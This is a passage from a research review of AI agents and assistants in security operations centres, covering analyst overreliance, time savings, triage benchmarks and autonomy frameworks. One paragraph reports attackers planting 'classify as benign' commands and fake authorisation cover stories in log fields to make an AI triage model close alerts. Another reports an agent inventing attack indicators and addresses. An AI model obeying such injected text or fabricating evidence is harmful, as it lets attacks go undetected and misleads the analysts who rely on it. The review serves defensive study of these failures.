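A list of corrections includes only the errors that somebody noticed. If analysts corrected eight mistakes, the tickets would show eight corrections whether the assistant had made ten mistakes or 40. Agreement between an analyst and the assistant does not show that a verdict was correct, because both can be wrong in the same way, and these analysts had seen the assistant's draft before they decided. The researchers accept that the analysts therefore cannot serve as independent judges of accuracy, and suggest having outside analysts redo some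 of the tickets.

The researchers had the raw tool results and coded the drafts for claims that those results did not support, which gives some protection against undetected inventions. They found no other fabricated evidence, though they also recorded two failed tool calls. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from an earlier test, in which an agent produced invented or irrelevant indicators of an attack on two of ten tickets. The agent sometimes made up an address and then sent it to a lookup tool. A screenshot of that lookup would also have been authentic, despite the made-up address. The test used a different model and is too small for a reliable comparison.

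It is harder to find cases where the assistant misread real evidence than cases where it invented evidence, especially if the analyst agreed with it. The most important tickets to recheck would be the 38 whose benign verdicts nobody questioned. Even if outside analysts found all 38 correct, considerable doubt would remain, because an assistant that wrongly clears 8 per cent of such cases would still get all 38 right about 4 per cent of the time.

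Letting analysts write their own instructions may also hide shared errors. On a measure of how much of a draft's wording reached the closing report, the median was 98 per cent with an analyst's own instructions and 70 per cent with the original ones. Scores on this measure run high, since a report written from scratch scores about 50 by mentioning the same addresses and machines. The researchers connect the increase with growing trust. But when they revised the shared instructions, changing only the layout, the median was 94 per cent, so much of the increase may come from formatting.

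Some analysts in this SOC stop looking up external addresses once they have an innocent explanation for the traffic, such as a software update. If they write that habit into the assistant's instructions, it will skip the same evidence. Its draft will then suit them better but be less likely to reveal something they overlooked.

The assistant had no official approval, and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers acknowledge that this probably encouraged caution and that trust might change if management endorsed it. Informal use seems common elsewhere. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a sponsored survey with 444 respondents, reports that 79 per cent of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow.

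### How much time the assistant saved

The three main users had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket. Before the deployment, the fastest had estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and the next had estimated 10 to 20. The slowest had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it is unclear whether this analyst saved any time. All three said they saved time, and the researchers put the saving at 30 to 50 per cent. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower, but analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked ones that suited it.

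The February workshop paper includes a more direct but very small comparison. Two of the researchers investigated eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, alternating the order. The averages below come from their published times.

| Order | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (four tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Agent first (four tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

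Anyone investigating a ticket for the second time already knows the answer, which explains much of the difference between the rows. On first attempts alone, the agent took 10.0 minutes, 37 per cent less than the 15.9 minutes taken by hand. That is close to the paper's figure of about 40 per cent, but the two methods were used on different tickets, and the people who timed the investigations had built the agent. On one ticket, the agent's tools could not decode the contents of the traffic, and a researcher had to do it from experience.

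Both comparisons suggest that the assistant saves time on routine work. One analyst said it left more time to analyse a ticket in depth. Neither paper measured whether analysts used the time that way, or how well they understood the cases they closed.

### Why practitioners fear overreliance and adopt the tools anyway

Thurner and colleagues provide a wider view, based on people's own accounts rather than observation of their work. Between January 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 25 people who worked in SOCs at 17 organisations and had used language models. Nine were security engineers, seven were analysts, six were managers or security chiefs, and three were "red teamers", who attack systems to test their defences.

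The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses of language models on an online whiteboard and ranked them by impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow and argued against their own design. In the last part, the interviewer asked how likely and how serious five risks would be: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, overreliance and data leaks.

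Overreliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Many participants also thought hallucinations came largely from a lack of information about the organisation, which a SOC could supply, whereas they blamed overreliance on people, citing fatigue, time pressure and how persuasive a well-written explanation can be. One manager said that because the tool works, someone might skip a review, and then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody consciously handed over. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the model's output.

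The two risks are linked, because relying on a model does harm only when the model is wrong. The ranking is better understood as a judgement about which problem will be harder to fix. The people who made it were interested enough in language models to volunteer for the study, and it was the researchers who had put overreliance on the list.

Many participants were still keen to adopt the tools, both because of competitive pressure and because, they argued, defenders had to keep up with attackers who already used AI. Security chiefs added that the number of alerts made automation unavoidable. As a safeguard, nearly everyone suggested having the model retrieve relevant documents from the organisation before it answers, but only one participant reported doing this. Several opinions about what models cannot do date from early 2025 and may no longer hold, but the worry about skipped reviews could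 grow as models improve and people have fewer reasons to check.

### Whether juniors still learn the job

Some participants in that study argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that the tools help juniors most. One engineer was pleased that junior analysts could ask a searchable assistant instead of interrupting senior staff, and a security chief said that an AI training system had made it much faster to bring in new employees. An analyst expected skills to erode, as map-reading has, until a SOC could no longer function without the models.

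ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports a survey of 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work. Of these, 37 per cent said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36 per cent said it had not. On entry-level jobs, 56 per cent thought AI had reduced the need for them, and 53 per cent thought it was creating new kinds. Most (62 per cent) did not think it had reduced the need for basic security skills. ISC2 has an interest in that answer because it sells certificates in those skills.

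A survey by Swimlane, which sells security automation, found less concern about learning. It polled 500 security professionals and leaders at American and British organisations that use AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 24 per cent said AI had limited their ability to build skills, and 47 per cent expected it to become harder to enter the profession. Ninety-two per cent were confident they could identify a wrong or incomplete AI recommendation, but this confidence is self-reported, and the Microsoft trial gives good reason to doubt it.

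A study of software developers suggests how the problem might arise. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), based on 13 interviews about interns and junior developers, found that the main test for using AI was whether they could check the result. It also describes a "formative paradox", in which easy, shallow learning with AI weakens the critical judgement that employers increasingly want. Junior analysts could face the same difficulty, but 13 interviews in another occupation are weak evidence that they do.

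None of these studies measured analysts' skill, which would require testing people without the assistant after they had trained with or without it. The university deployment cannot show how training with the assistant affects skill, because its users had all spent at least six months in the SOC. Towards the end, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the assistant's name). That shows dependence but not necessarily a loss of ability, since this analyst had learned to work without it. Student analysts there stay for only one or two years, so if the SOC gave newcomers the assistant from their first day, after two years it could have hardly any student analysts who had ever done the job without it.

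## Where AI agents fail when they investigate alerts

Recorded attacks, unlike the university's tickets, come with ground truth, so researchers can tell which of an agent's verdicts are wrong. If they also store every search the agent makes, they can see how its mistakes arise. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how five kinds of AI agent triaged the same 1,247 alerts. In results published in October 2026, each kind dismissed at least 40 per cent of the alerts that came from attacks.

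### Five agents, one set of alerts

The alerts came from a four-day recording of a test network, which the researchers replayed into a SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time. It could search for related alerts, look up an address or a user, or ask for counts and unusual patterns. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert. Attacks had caused 225 of the alerts.

All five agents ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so they differed only in how they organised the work. Some of the counts below are calculated from percentages in the paper.

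| Agent | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last | 116 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 |

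Processing more text did not help the agents catch more attacks. Direct-Prompt processed the least text and missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification processed over six times as much and missed the most. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine made most of its changes without any new record, so the agent was only reinterpreting what it already had.

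The miss rates are a poor estimate of how many intrusions such agents would miss. In 220 of the 225 attack alerts, a web server had rejected a request from someone guessing page names or probing WordPress (software for running websites) for weaknesses. Some SOCs deliberately close alerts about failed attacks. The researchers also counted alerts rather than attacks. One scan can set off a hundred alerts, and an analyst needs to see only one of them.

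The sample also had no harmless alerts of this kind, although broken links and mistyped addresses produce them on any real network. A filter that escalated every alert from the two rules for rejected web requests would have caught 220 of the 225 with no false alarms, outperforming every agent in the study. The records of what the agents looked up are more informative than the scores.

### From an empty search to a missed attack

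The central failure goes roughly like this, in an invented case:

1. An alert reports that a web server rejected a request for a page called "old-backup".
2. The agent searches for other requests for that page and finds none.
3. It concludes that there was no related activity, so somebody probably followed a broken link.
4. It dismisses the alert, and no person looks at it again.

The search result is accurate, but it would be the same during an attack, because an attacker guessing page names has no reason to try the same name twice. A search for the sender's address would have found the other guesses.

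Depending on the agent, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing. Tsegai and colleagues don't give the count for each agent. The agents dismissed a larger share of attack alerts when every search came back empty. ReAct dismissed 69 of 70 in that situation, against 47 of 155 when it found at least one record. Self-Refine dismissed 50 of 52, against 65 of 173. Direct-Prompt was the least affected, dismissing 44 of 55, against 47 of 170. Across all five agents, 211 of the 602 wrongly dismissed attack alerts followed investigations that had found nothing.

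Finding nothing was practically no evidence of whether an alert was harmless. When the agents found nothing and dismissed the alert, they were right 937 times out of 1,148, or 82 per cent, but 82 per cent of all the alerts in the sample were harmless.

An agent that keeps searching can also end up dismissing a real attack because its searches return nothing. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9 per cent after two empty results. Part of this difference may arise because alerts with few related records are harder to judge. Still, none of the five agents had a step for checking whether it had searched enough before closing an alert. On average, four of them found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody reviews dismissals.

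### How AIDA decides to close an alert

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, which divides an investigation among four components. One, the Strategist, decides what to look for. Another, the Executor, is an ordinary program without a language model that runs the searches and writes the results to a permanent log called the Investigation Ledger. The log distinguishes searches that found nothing from searches that failed to run. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite the log entries that support it.

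The Adversary then checks that verdict against the ledger, without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that specific evidence is missing. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

To close an alert, the Judge needs evidence that positively explains the activity as harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify the closure. Under its instructions, a lack of related events is not sufficient by itself. Escalation requires concrete evidence of an attack.

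In one case, the Strategist classified seven logins to a mailbox in three minutes as an attack, with 95 per cent confidence. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, also with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent). It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the earlier agents. Only 12 of those 230 escalations were false alarms. However, AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning. One of those four misses concerned an attacker gaining extra privileges on a machine, which is much more serious than a rejected web request. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but AIDA's good result applies almost entirely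 to web scans.

### What the challenge added

The researchers also tested removing roles one at a time, using a smaller set of 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Version | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Text processed per alert (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
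| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge made a statistically significant difference to the overall score, but removing the Adversary did not. The full system raised four fewer false alarms than the Strategist alone but missed just as many attack alerts.

The main test fits this pattern. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly changing an escalation to a dismissal. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had marked for dismissal, and it never requested a second round. The strict rule for closing alerts therefore seems to have worked mainly through the Strategist, which averaged 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation.

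The Strategist's instructions probably account for much of the improvement. They tell it to try different search terms and time windows when a search finds little. They also state that for scans the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack, which suits this sample because nearly all its attack alerts came from scans. The researchers had tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. They report no test of the five earlier agents with the same instructions, so it is unclear whether the extra roles helped beyond what better instructions would have achieved.

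AIDA did hold up on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. The one it missed closely resembles the invented case above. The Strategist searched for a page name that appeared only once in a scan and found only the original alert. All three roles agreed to dismiss the alert. The Adversary and the Judge cannot run searches, so they can notice a gap in the evidence only if something in the ledger indicates it.

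### What a verdict score hides

Some tests would never reveal this failure, because the agent doesn't have to find the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark called SIABENCH. Its triage part gives the agent an alert with the relevant recording of network traffic and scores only the verdict. GPT-5 got 98 per cent right on one set of 100 alerts and 97 per cent on another of 35. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 96 and 89 per cent.

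SIABENCH's other part consists of 229 questions about 25 real attacks, such as which file the attacker downloaded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of eleven models, answered an average of 82 per cent of the questions in each case correctly, but got every answer right in only eight of the 25 cases. Some errors also led to later ones. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic could not answer later questions about that PDF. Because every case was an attack, a verdict of "malicious" would have been correct even when the model had misunderstood much of what happened.

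Begimher, Leo and colleagues (April 2026) tried to measure this gap in *SIR-Bench*, using 794 simulated incidents in Amazon's cloud. They use the term "alert parroting" for an agent that restates the alert without discovering anything, so they scored both the agent's verdicts and how many of the facts that require a search it had found. Their agent, which ran on an unnamed frontier model, recognised 97.1 per cent of attacks and 73.4 per cent of false alarms. They report that it found 41.9 per cent of the new facts, but their figures for the four types of attack average only about 34 per cent. The scoring compares wording, so it may have marked some correct findings as missing.

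In the cases involving malicious files, the agent gave the right verdict on 96 per cent of the attacks but found only 18 per cent of the new facts. It had only the log of actions in the cloud account, which does not record the programs that run on a machine. It also labelled more than half of the harmless cases in this category as attacks, so many of its correct verdicts may reflect a general tendency to escalate rather than evidence it found.

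AI models can reason badly about an attack even when they are given the right logs. In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models selected log extracts and asked how far an attack had progressed. In one example, a web server's log shows a request containing a command to print the file of user accounts, followed by a success code. The log establishes that the request arrived, but only the machine's own records show that the command ran, and only the network traffic shows that the file's contents were sent out. The best model chose the correct answer from four options 44 per cent of the time, and some correct answers came with flawed reasoning. One of the options was that the evidence was insufficient, which a model cannot choose when asked only whether activity is malicious or benign.

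### How newer models do

GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old when Tsegai and colleagues published their study, and newer models investigate much better. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from the security company Legion Security, tested agents on 74 types of attack hidden among hundreds of thousands of simulated events. Searches by agents using GPT-5.5 returned 89 to 97 per cent of the attack events, and their reports named 82 to 88 per cent of the addresses and domains involved. However, 28 to 39 per cent of the addresses and domains they named had nothing to do with the attack, so an analyst who blocked everything on the list would cut off some legitimate services.

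The agents did worst on attacks in which nothing stood out. They reached between 38 and 75 per cent of the expected conclusions on fraud that diverts invoice payments through ordinary-looking emails over several weeks. They also struggled with cases where employees stole data using their own valid passwords. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 did not do clearly better overall. Every case in LEGION is an attack, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent would wrongly close one.

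*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar weakness when it tested 23 models on the disks of ten hacked machines. The models dealt well with what the alerts pointed to but often missed traces that no alert mentioned, such as what an intruder had set up to get back in. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4 per cent, but no model completed any of the ten cases.

The most recent evidence on wrongly closed alerts is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a November study of a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Gemini 4, at a low reasoning setting, cut the false alarms that reached analysts from 32.7 to 3.3 a day. It also closed 21 of 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, so analysts received no alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. Giving the model tools to investigate reduced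 that number only to nine and let through nearly three times as many false alarms.

Canale's count of lost attacks is more useful to a SOC than a count of closed alerts. In a later version, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when it was highly confident. The model still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but at least one other alert remained for every attack. On three new simulations, however, four of the 23 attacks that depended on the model's verdict were lost.

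Canale also let simulated attackers write text into fields they controlled, such as the name of a program. Blunt commands to "classify as benign" rarely worked, but cover stories were more effective, such as the claim that a debugging program was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SRE is site reliability engineering). A claim like this can supply an innocent explanation when a search finds nothing, so an analyst needs to know whether the explanation came from the company's records or from the suspicious activity itself.

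### A trace that a person can check

A search can find nothing because the event never happened, the query was too narrow (as on one of the university's tickets), the lookup failed, or nobody collects the relevant log. The last problem is common. In *SherAgent* (2026), a study of over 10,000 real alerts, lost data was one of the main obstacles to investigations by language models.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labelling each piece of required evidence as found, searched for but not found, not retrieved because of an error, or out of date. For the second label, *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) applies a useful rule that a missing record justifies a "no" only if the source is complete for the exact question. For example, a complete login log for Monday can't show whether anyone logged in on Tuesday.

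An illustrative trace for the "old-backup" alert could apply both ideas.

| Search | Source and period | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests for the same page | Web server log, one hour either side | Only the original alert | Nothing either way |
| Other requests from the same address | Web server log, one hour either side | 412 requests for 400 different pages, 9 of them successful | Somebody is guessing page names |
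| Logins from that address | Login log, same day, complete | No match | The address did not log in that day |
| Programs started on the web server | The server's activity log | Lookup failed | Unknown whether an attack succeeded |

The trace should also list each explanation the agent rejected and the reason. In this case, it should note that a broken link could explain one failed request but not requests for 400 pages. Without that entry, an analyst cannot tell whether the agent considered a broken link. P1 similarly dropped a DNS theory and left no sign of why.

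An analyst can use the table to work out how the verdict could be wrong. If the agent proposed closing the alert as a failed scan, the last row would be the reason to refuse, because nine requests succeeded and nobody knows what they did. A verdict and a fluent summary could easily omit that row.

The program that runs the searches can fill in the first three columns itself, as AIDA's Executor does, so that a language model can't invent a result. The last column and the rejected explanations are the model's interpretation, which an analyst should check. The program also can't list a source that nobody connected to it, so the SOC needs a separate inventory of its logs that shows which machines aren't sending any.

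AIDA's ledger contains much of this information, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test whether it helps analysts catch errors. Reading every ledger would be impractical, since the seven missed attack alerts were among 1,017 that AIDA closed. Checking only the closures with an empty search would have covered four of the seven, but analysts would still have hundreds of ledgers to read, because AIDA averaged more than one empty result per investigation, mostly on harmless alerts. A better filter might pick out closures in which the missing record could have changed the verdict, but someone would have to specify those records in advance for each kind of alert.

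## Proposals for dividing the work between analyst and AI

A SOC that uses an agent such as AIDA has to choose which decisions the agent may make alone and what the analyst should see before making the others.

Before language models could investigate an alert, Gomez, Mancuso and Staheli (2019) drew up a roadmap for human-machine teaming in *Considerations for Human-Machine Teaming in Cybersecurity*. It covered three stages of the work: organising data, using analytic tools and reaching a judgement. Earlier research on human-machine teams had often concerned people supervising unmanned vehicles, whose movements they could see and correct. An analyst can't tell whether a program has interpreted a network correctly by watching it run, so Gomez and colleagues wanted tools to record how they reached each finding. They also suggested that software should regularly generate harmless events, such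 as network connections, and check that each one is recorded in storage. This would help analysts know whether their logs are complete, an awareness requirement that later proposals mostly neglect. Gomez and colleagues did not test their ideas on analysts.

SOCs now have some of this. The university's assistant shows the raw result of each query, and AIDA's ledger distinguishes a failed search from an empty one, though neither system tests the sensors. Two-way teamwork is rarer. Ndichu and colleagues classified 87 studies of AI for handling alerts, from a search that ended in April 2026. The software works alone in 55 of them and informs a person's decision in 25, while people and software adapt to each other in only seven. Seven may be an overcount, because one is a field study of 45 analysts putting questions to GPT-4, and 41 per cent of their exchanges were one-off conversations. Only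 nine of the 87 studies used real SOC alerts or a working deployment.

### Autonomy that depends on the stakes

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. It defines five levels and gives each a range on an autonomy score from 0 to 1.

| Level | Score | What the AI does | Who approves |
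|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing | Analysts do all the work by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | An analyst approves each action |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares and starts routine responses | An analyst approves critical ones, such as isolating an important server |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates infected machines | Nobody in advance; analysts supervise and take cases the AI finds uncertain |
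| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Handles incidents from detection to recovery | Nobody in advance; analysts set policy and audit decisions |

The score depends on how complex and risky the task is and how far analysts trust the AI, all rated from 0 to 1:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Suppose the task is isolating a hospital's payroll server, with complexity 0.6, risk 0.9 and both weights 0.5, so the first bracket is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If trust is 0.4, autonomy is 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55, which is Level 2, so an analyst must approve. If trust rises to 0.7, autonomy becomes 0.775 and the task moves to Level 3, where the AI can isolate the server by itself. At a trust of 0.9 the task reaches Level 4, although the server is just as important as before.

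At full trust, the formula therefore gives the AI full autonomy over any task, however risky. Trust is itself a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, its past performance and its certainty. With equal weights, an AI that explains itself perfectly and reports no uncertainty, but scores 0.5 for past performance, gets a trust score of 0.83. Its autonomy score for the payroll server would then be 0.875, just short of Level 4. This is worrying because fluent, confident explanations can lead people to accept wrong verdicts.

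The framework's written description is more cautious than its formula. A new detection model might start by monitoring passively and take an active role only once its accuracy is confirmed. For containment, the AI first recommends actions, then carries out predefined ones after an analyst confirms them, and later handles low-risk incidents alone. Mohsin and colleagues still send critical cases to people at Level 3, but they don't set a threshold for giving the AI more autonomy. A SOC that adopted the levels would do better to set a fixed limit on the AI's autonomy for each kind of action, regardless of how much the AI is trusted.

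*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a better basis for such ceilings, with five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. The term "risk" tends to lump these together. Blocking an address for an hour is easy to undo, whereas wiping a machine can destroy evidence. A wrongly closed alert will stay closed unless someone notices the mistake, even though anyone can reopen it. On these criteria, a SOC might let an AI block an address without being asked, but still have people check some of the alerts it closes.

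Mohsin and colleagues tested their framework in exercises that simulated attacks on a port, with a red team of four and a blue team of ten. An assistant called CyberAlly, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, helped the defenders. The researchers report that investigation time fell from three hours to one, and that the share of false alarms fell from 70 to 35 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because no control group faced the same attacks and because CyberAlly had trained on data from exercises in the same series. In one scenario it isolated controllers on an autonomous train system, which seems a strange task to hand over early. The researchers treat the analysts' growing trust as a success, but they did not plant errors to test whether the analysts still noticed them.

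Two newer designs require human approval for certain actions. *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks ways of containing an attack partly by their effect on the business, and sends high-risk ones to a person. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) requires a person to click to approve any change to the network, and its agent can't give a verdict without evidence from at least two sources. The paper reports a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to human approval, which is hardly enough time to read the evidence. Its other results measure processing speed and accuracy on recorded attacks, so they provide little evidence about the quality of human approval.

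All these schemes handle one awareness requirement well, projecting what harm could follow, because they use the possible harm to help decide who gets the case. They do less for the other requirements in a goal breakdown like the one for the payroll clerk's login. An approver who knows that the server is critical still has to find out who logged in, whether the activity fits that person's job and which logs are missing. Mohsin and colleagues want the AI to show its sources and uncertainty, but requiring approval doesn't ensure that the approver reads them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* notes that the analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI supplied wrong information. An approval step can therefore make a person responsible without giving them the information they need to judge the case.

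### Matching confidence to the cost of a mistake

An alert with a 20 per cent chance of being an attack may still be worth keeping open. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) argue that the right response depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. They assume that a missed attack is ten times as serious as a false alarm.

If p is the probability that an alert is malicious, closing it costs 10 × p on average and escalating it costs 1 × (1 − p). At 20 per cent, closing costs 2 and escalating only 0.8. The two costs are equal at:

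threshold = false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + missed-attack cost) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 0.0909

The analyst should therefore escalate anything with at least a 9.1 per cent chance of being an attack. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20 per cent of the alerts scored at 20 per cent are attacks. Detectors' raw scores are often not calibrated, so Chowdhury and Tanvir correct them first. Their proposed display shows the corrected probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate or close.

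Under a further rule, analysts should escalate alerts labelled highly uncertain even when they fall below the threshold. In the tested version this rule has no effect, because the label applies only to probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent, well above the 9.1 per cent threshold. An alert at 9 per cent gets the label "low uncertainty" even though the choice of whether to escalate it is almost evenly balanced, so the label could easily mislead an analyst.

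To test the idea, the researchers ran two standard detection models, logistic regression and a random forest, on recorded network traffic. They used three fixed rules to simulate analysts. The baseline rule escalated anything with a raw score of at least 0.5. The second used a threshold of 0.7 to represent a person who acts only on high confidence. The third applied the threshold of 0.0909 to corrected probabilities.

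| Rule | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Corrected score, 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The fall in missed attacks is large, but lowering a threshold can never increase the number missed. The third rule also changes the scores and the threshold together, so the table doesn't show how much the correction contributed. More importantly, no person saw the display, so the results describe an analyst who always follows the recommendation, and real analysts may not. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study for 40 people (25 students and 15 practitioners) but had not yet run it. In Rajhans's earlier experiment with explanations, people did worst when they had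 only a confidence bar.

The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed cost ratio. If a missed intrusion cost 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.01 per cent. That is roughly the share of NCSA's alerts that came from successful attacks, so an average alert would already be close to the threshold. A single ratio also treats a payroll server and a canteen booking system alike, though the researchers suggest varying it by machine in future.

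This proposal partly meets the requirement to know whether the evidence is good enough to decide now, by making the consequences of being wrong explicit. It does not cover what the evidence consists of, including whether any logs were missing.

### Helping the analyst choose what to look at

In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), the AI suggests which information to examine and the analyst decides the verdict. Like the Penn State team's state machines, the system learns from records of earlier investigations, but it learns which kinds of information people asked for instead of which attack patterns they found.

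The researchers had no suitable records from real analysts, so they trained programs to act as analysts. Each simulated analyst received an alert and requested groups of data, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, until it was ready to name the type of attack. It earned points for correct, confident answers. It also gained 0.2 points for requesting something new and lost only 0.02 for each request, so it had little reason to limit its requests, unlike an analyst with a long queue.

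ContextBuddy then learned to imitate these investigations. In the method that worked best, one program generates sequences of requests and a second classifies sequences as generated or recorded. The first improves until the two kinds are hard to tell apart. When a new alert arrives, ContextBuddy uses this training to select the groups of data that should lead to a confident, correct answer. The screen shows those data with typical past values and marks how each item counts for or against each type of attack. ContextBuddy doesn't recommend a verdict, although the markings may make one fairly obvious.

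Thirteen people tried ContextBuddy, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts with all the data, four with only the data it selected, and four in an "iterative" version where they could add to the selection.

| Condition | Correct answers, out of 52 | Accuracy | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 34 | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's selection only | 45 | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
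| Selection that people could change | 34 | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

The improvement with the fixed selection is promising and statistically significant (p = 0.008). But seven of the eleven extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, harmless traffic that the software tended to mistake for an attack. Nobody got these right with all the data, and seven of the 13 did with the selection. The gain might be much smaller with a different mix of alerts.

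It is less clear why accuracy fell back when people could add data. They always did this part last, so they may have been tired. Its four alerts were the same for everyone and may have been harder. Participants also said they seemed to be using two versions of ContextBuddy, which sometimes gave conflicting evidence. An expert might resolve such a conflict, but these participants had little basis for choosing.

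The condition that worked best is also the most worrying for oversight, because participants couldn't see what the selection left out and had no way to notice if it omitted the one record that contradicted the rest. ContextBuddy supports perception by putting useful facts in front of the analyst, and may help with comprehension. It doesn't cover facts that nobody has recorded, such as whether a manager approved the traffic, or show whether a log is missing. It was tested with simulated analysts and 13 people, almost all novices, so its benefit for working analysts is unknown.

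### When people can review only some of the alerts

All these proposals need someone with time to check. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) models what happens when analysts can review only part of the queue. Three detectors together flag 98.4 per cent of attacks and 14.3 per cent of harmless events. In the model, analysts review a random share of these alerts, and software acts on the rest automatically, for example by isolating a machine. The analysts confirm 90 per cent of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false alarms.

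If r is the share of alerts that analysts review, the formulas are:

final detection = 0.984 × (0.90 × r + 1 − r)

final false-alarm rate = 0.143 × (0.05 × r + 1 − r)

With full review, r is 1, so detection is 0.984 × 0.90 = 0.885 and the false-alarm rate is 0.143 × 0.05 = 0.007. With 12 per cent review, detection is 0.972 and the false-alarm rate is 0.126. These figures match the paper's, except for a negligible difference in detection with 12 per cent review, which the paper gives as 0.971. The next table applies the formulas to 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks, the proportion the paper assumes.

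| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on, out of 200 | Harmless events acted on, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 1,398 |
| 12% | 194 | 1,238 |
| 25% | 192 | 1,066 |
| 100% | 177 | 70 |

Full review loses about 20 attacks because the analyst wrongly dismisses a tenth of the 197 that the system flagged. Review can only lower detection in this model, because software acts on every unreviewed alert, so a flagged attack counts as caught unless the analyst dismisses it, and nobody looks at the three attacks that the system missed. The high detection rate without review also depends on software acting against 1,398 harmless events, which few organisations would tolerate if it meant cutting off people's computers.

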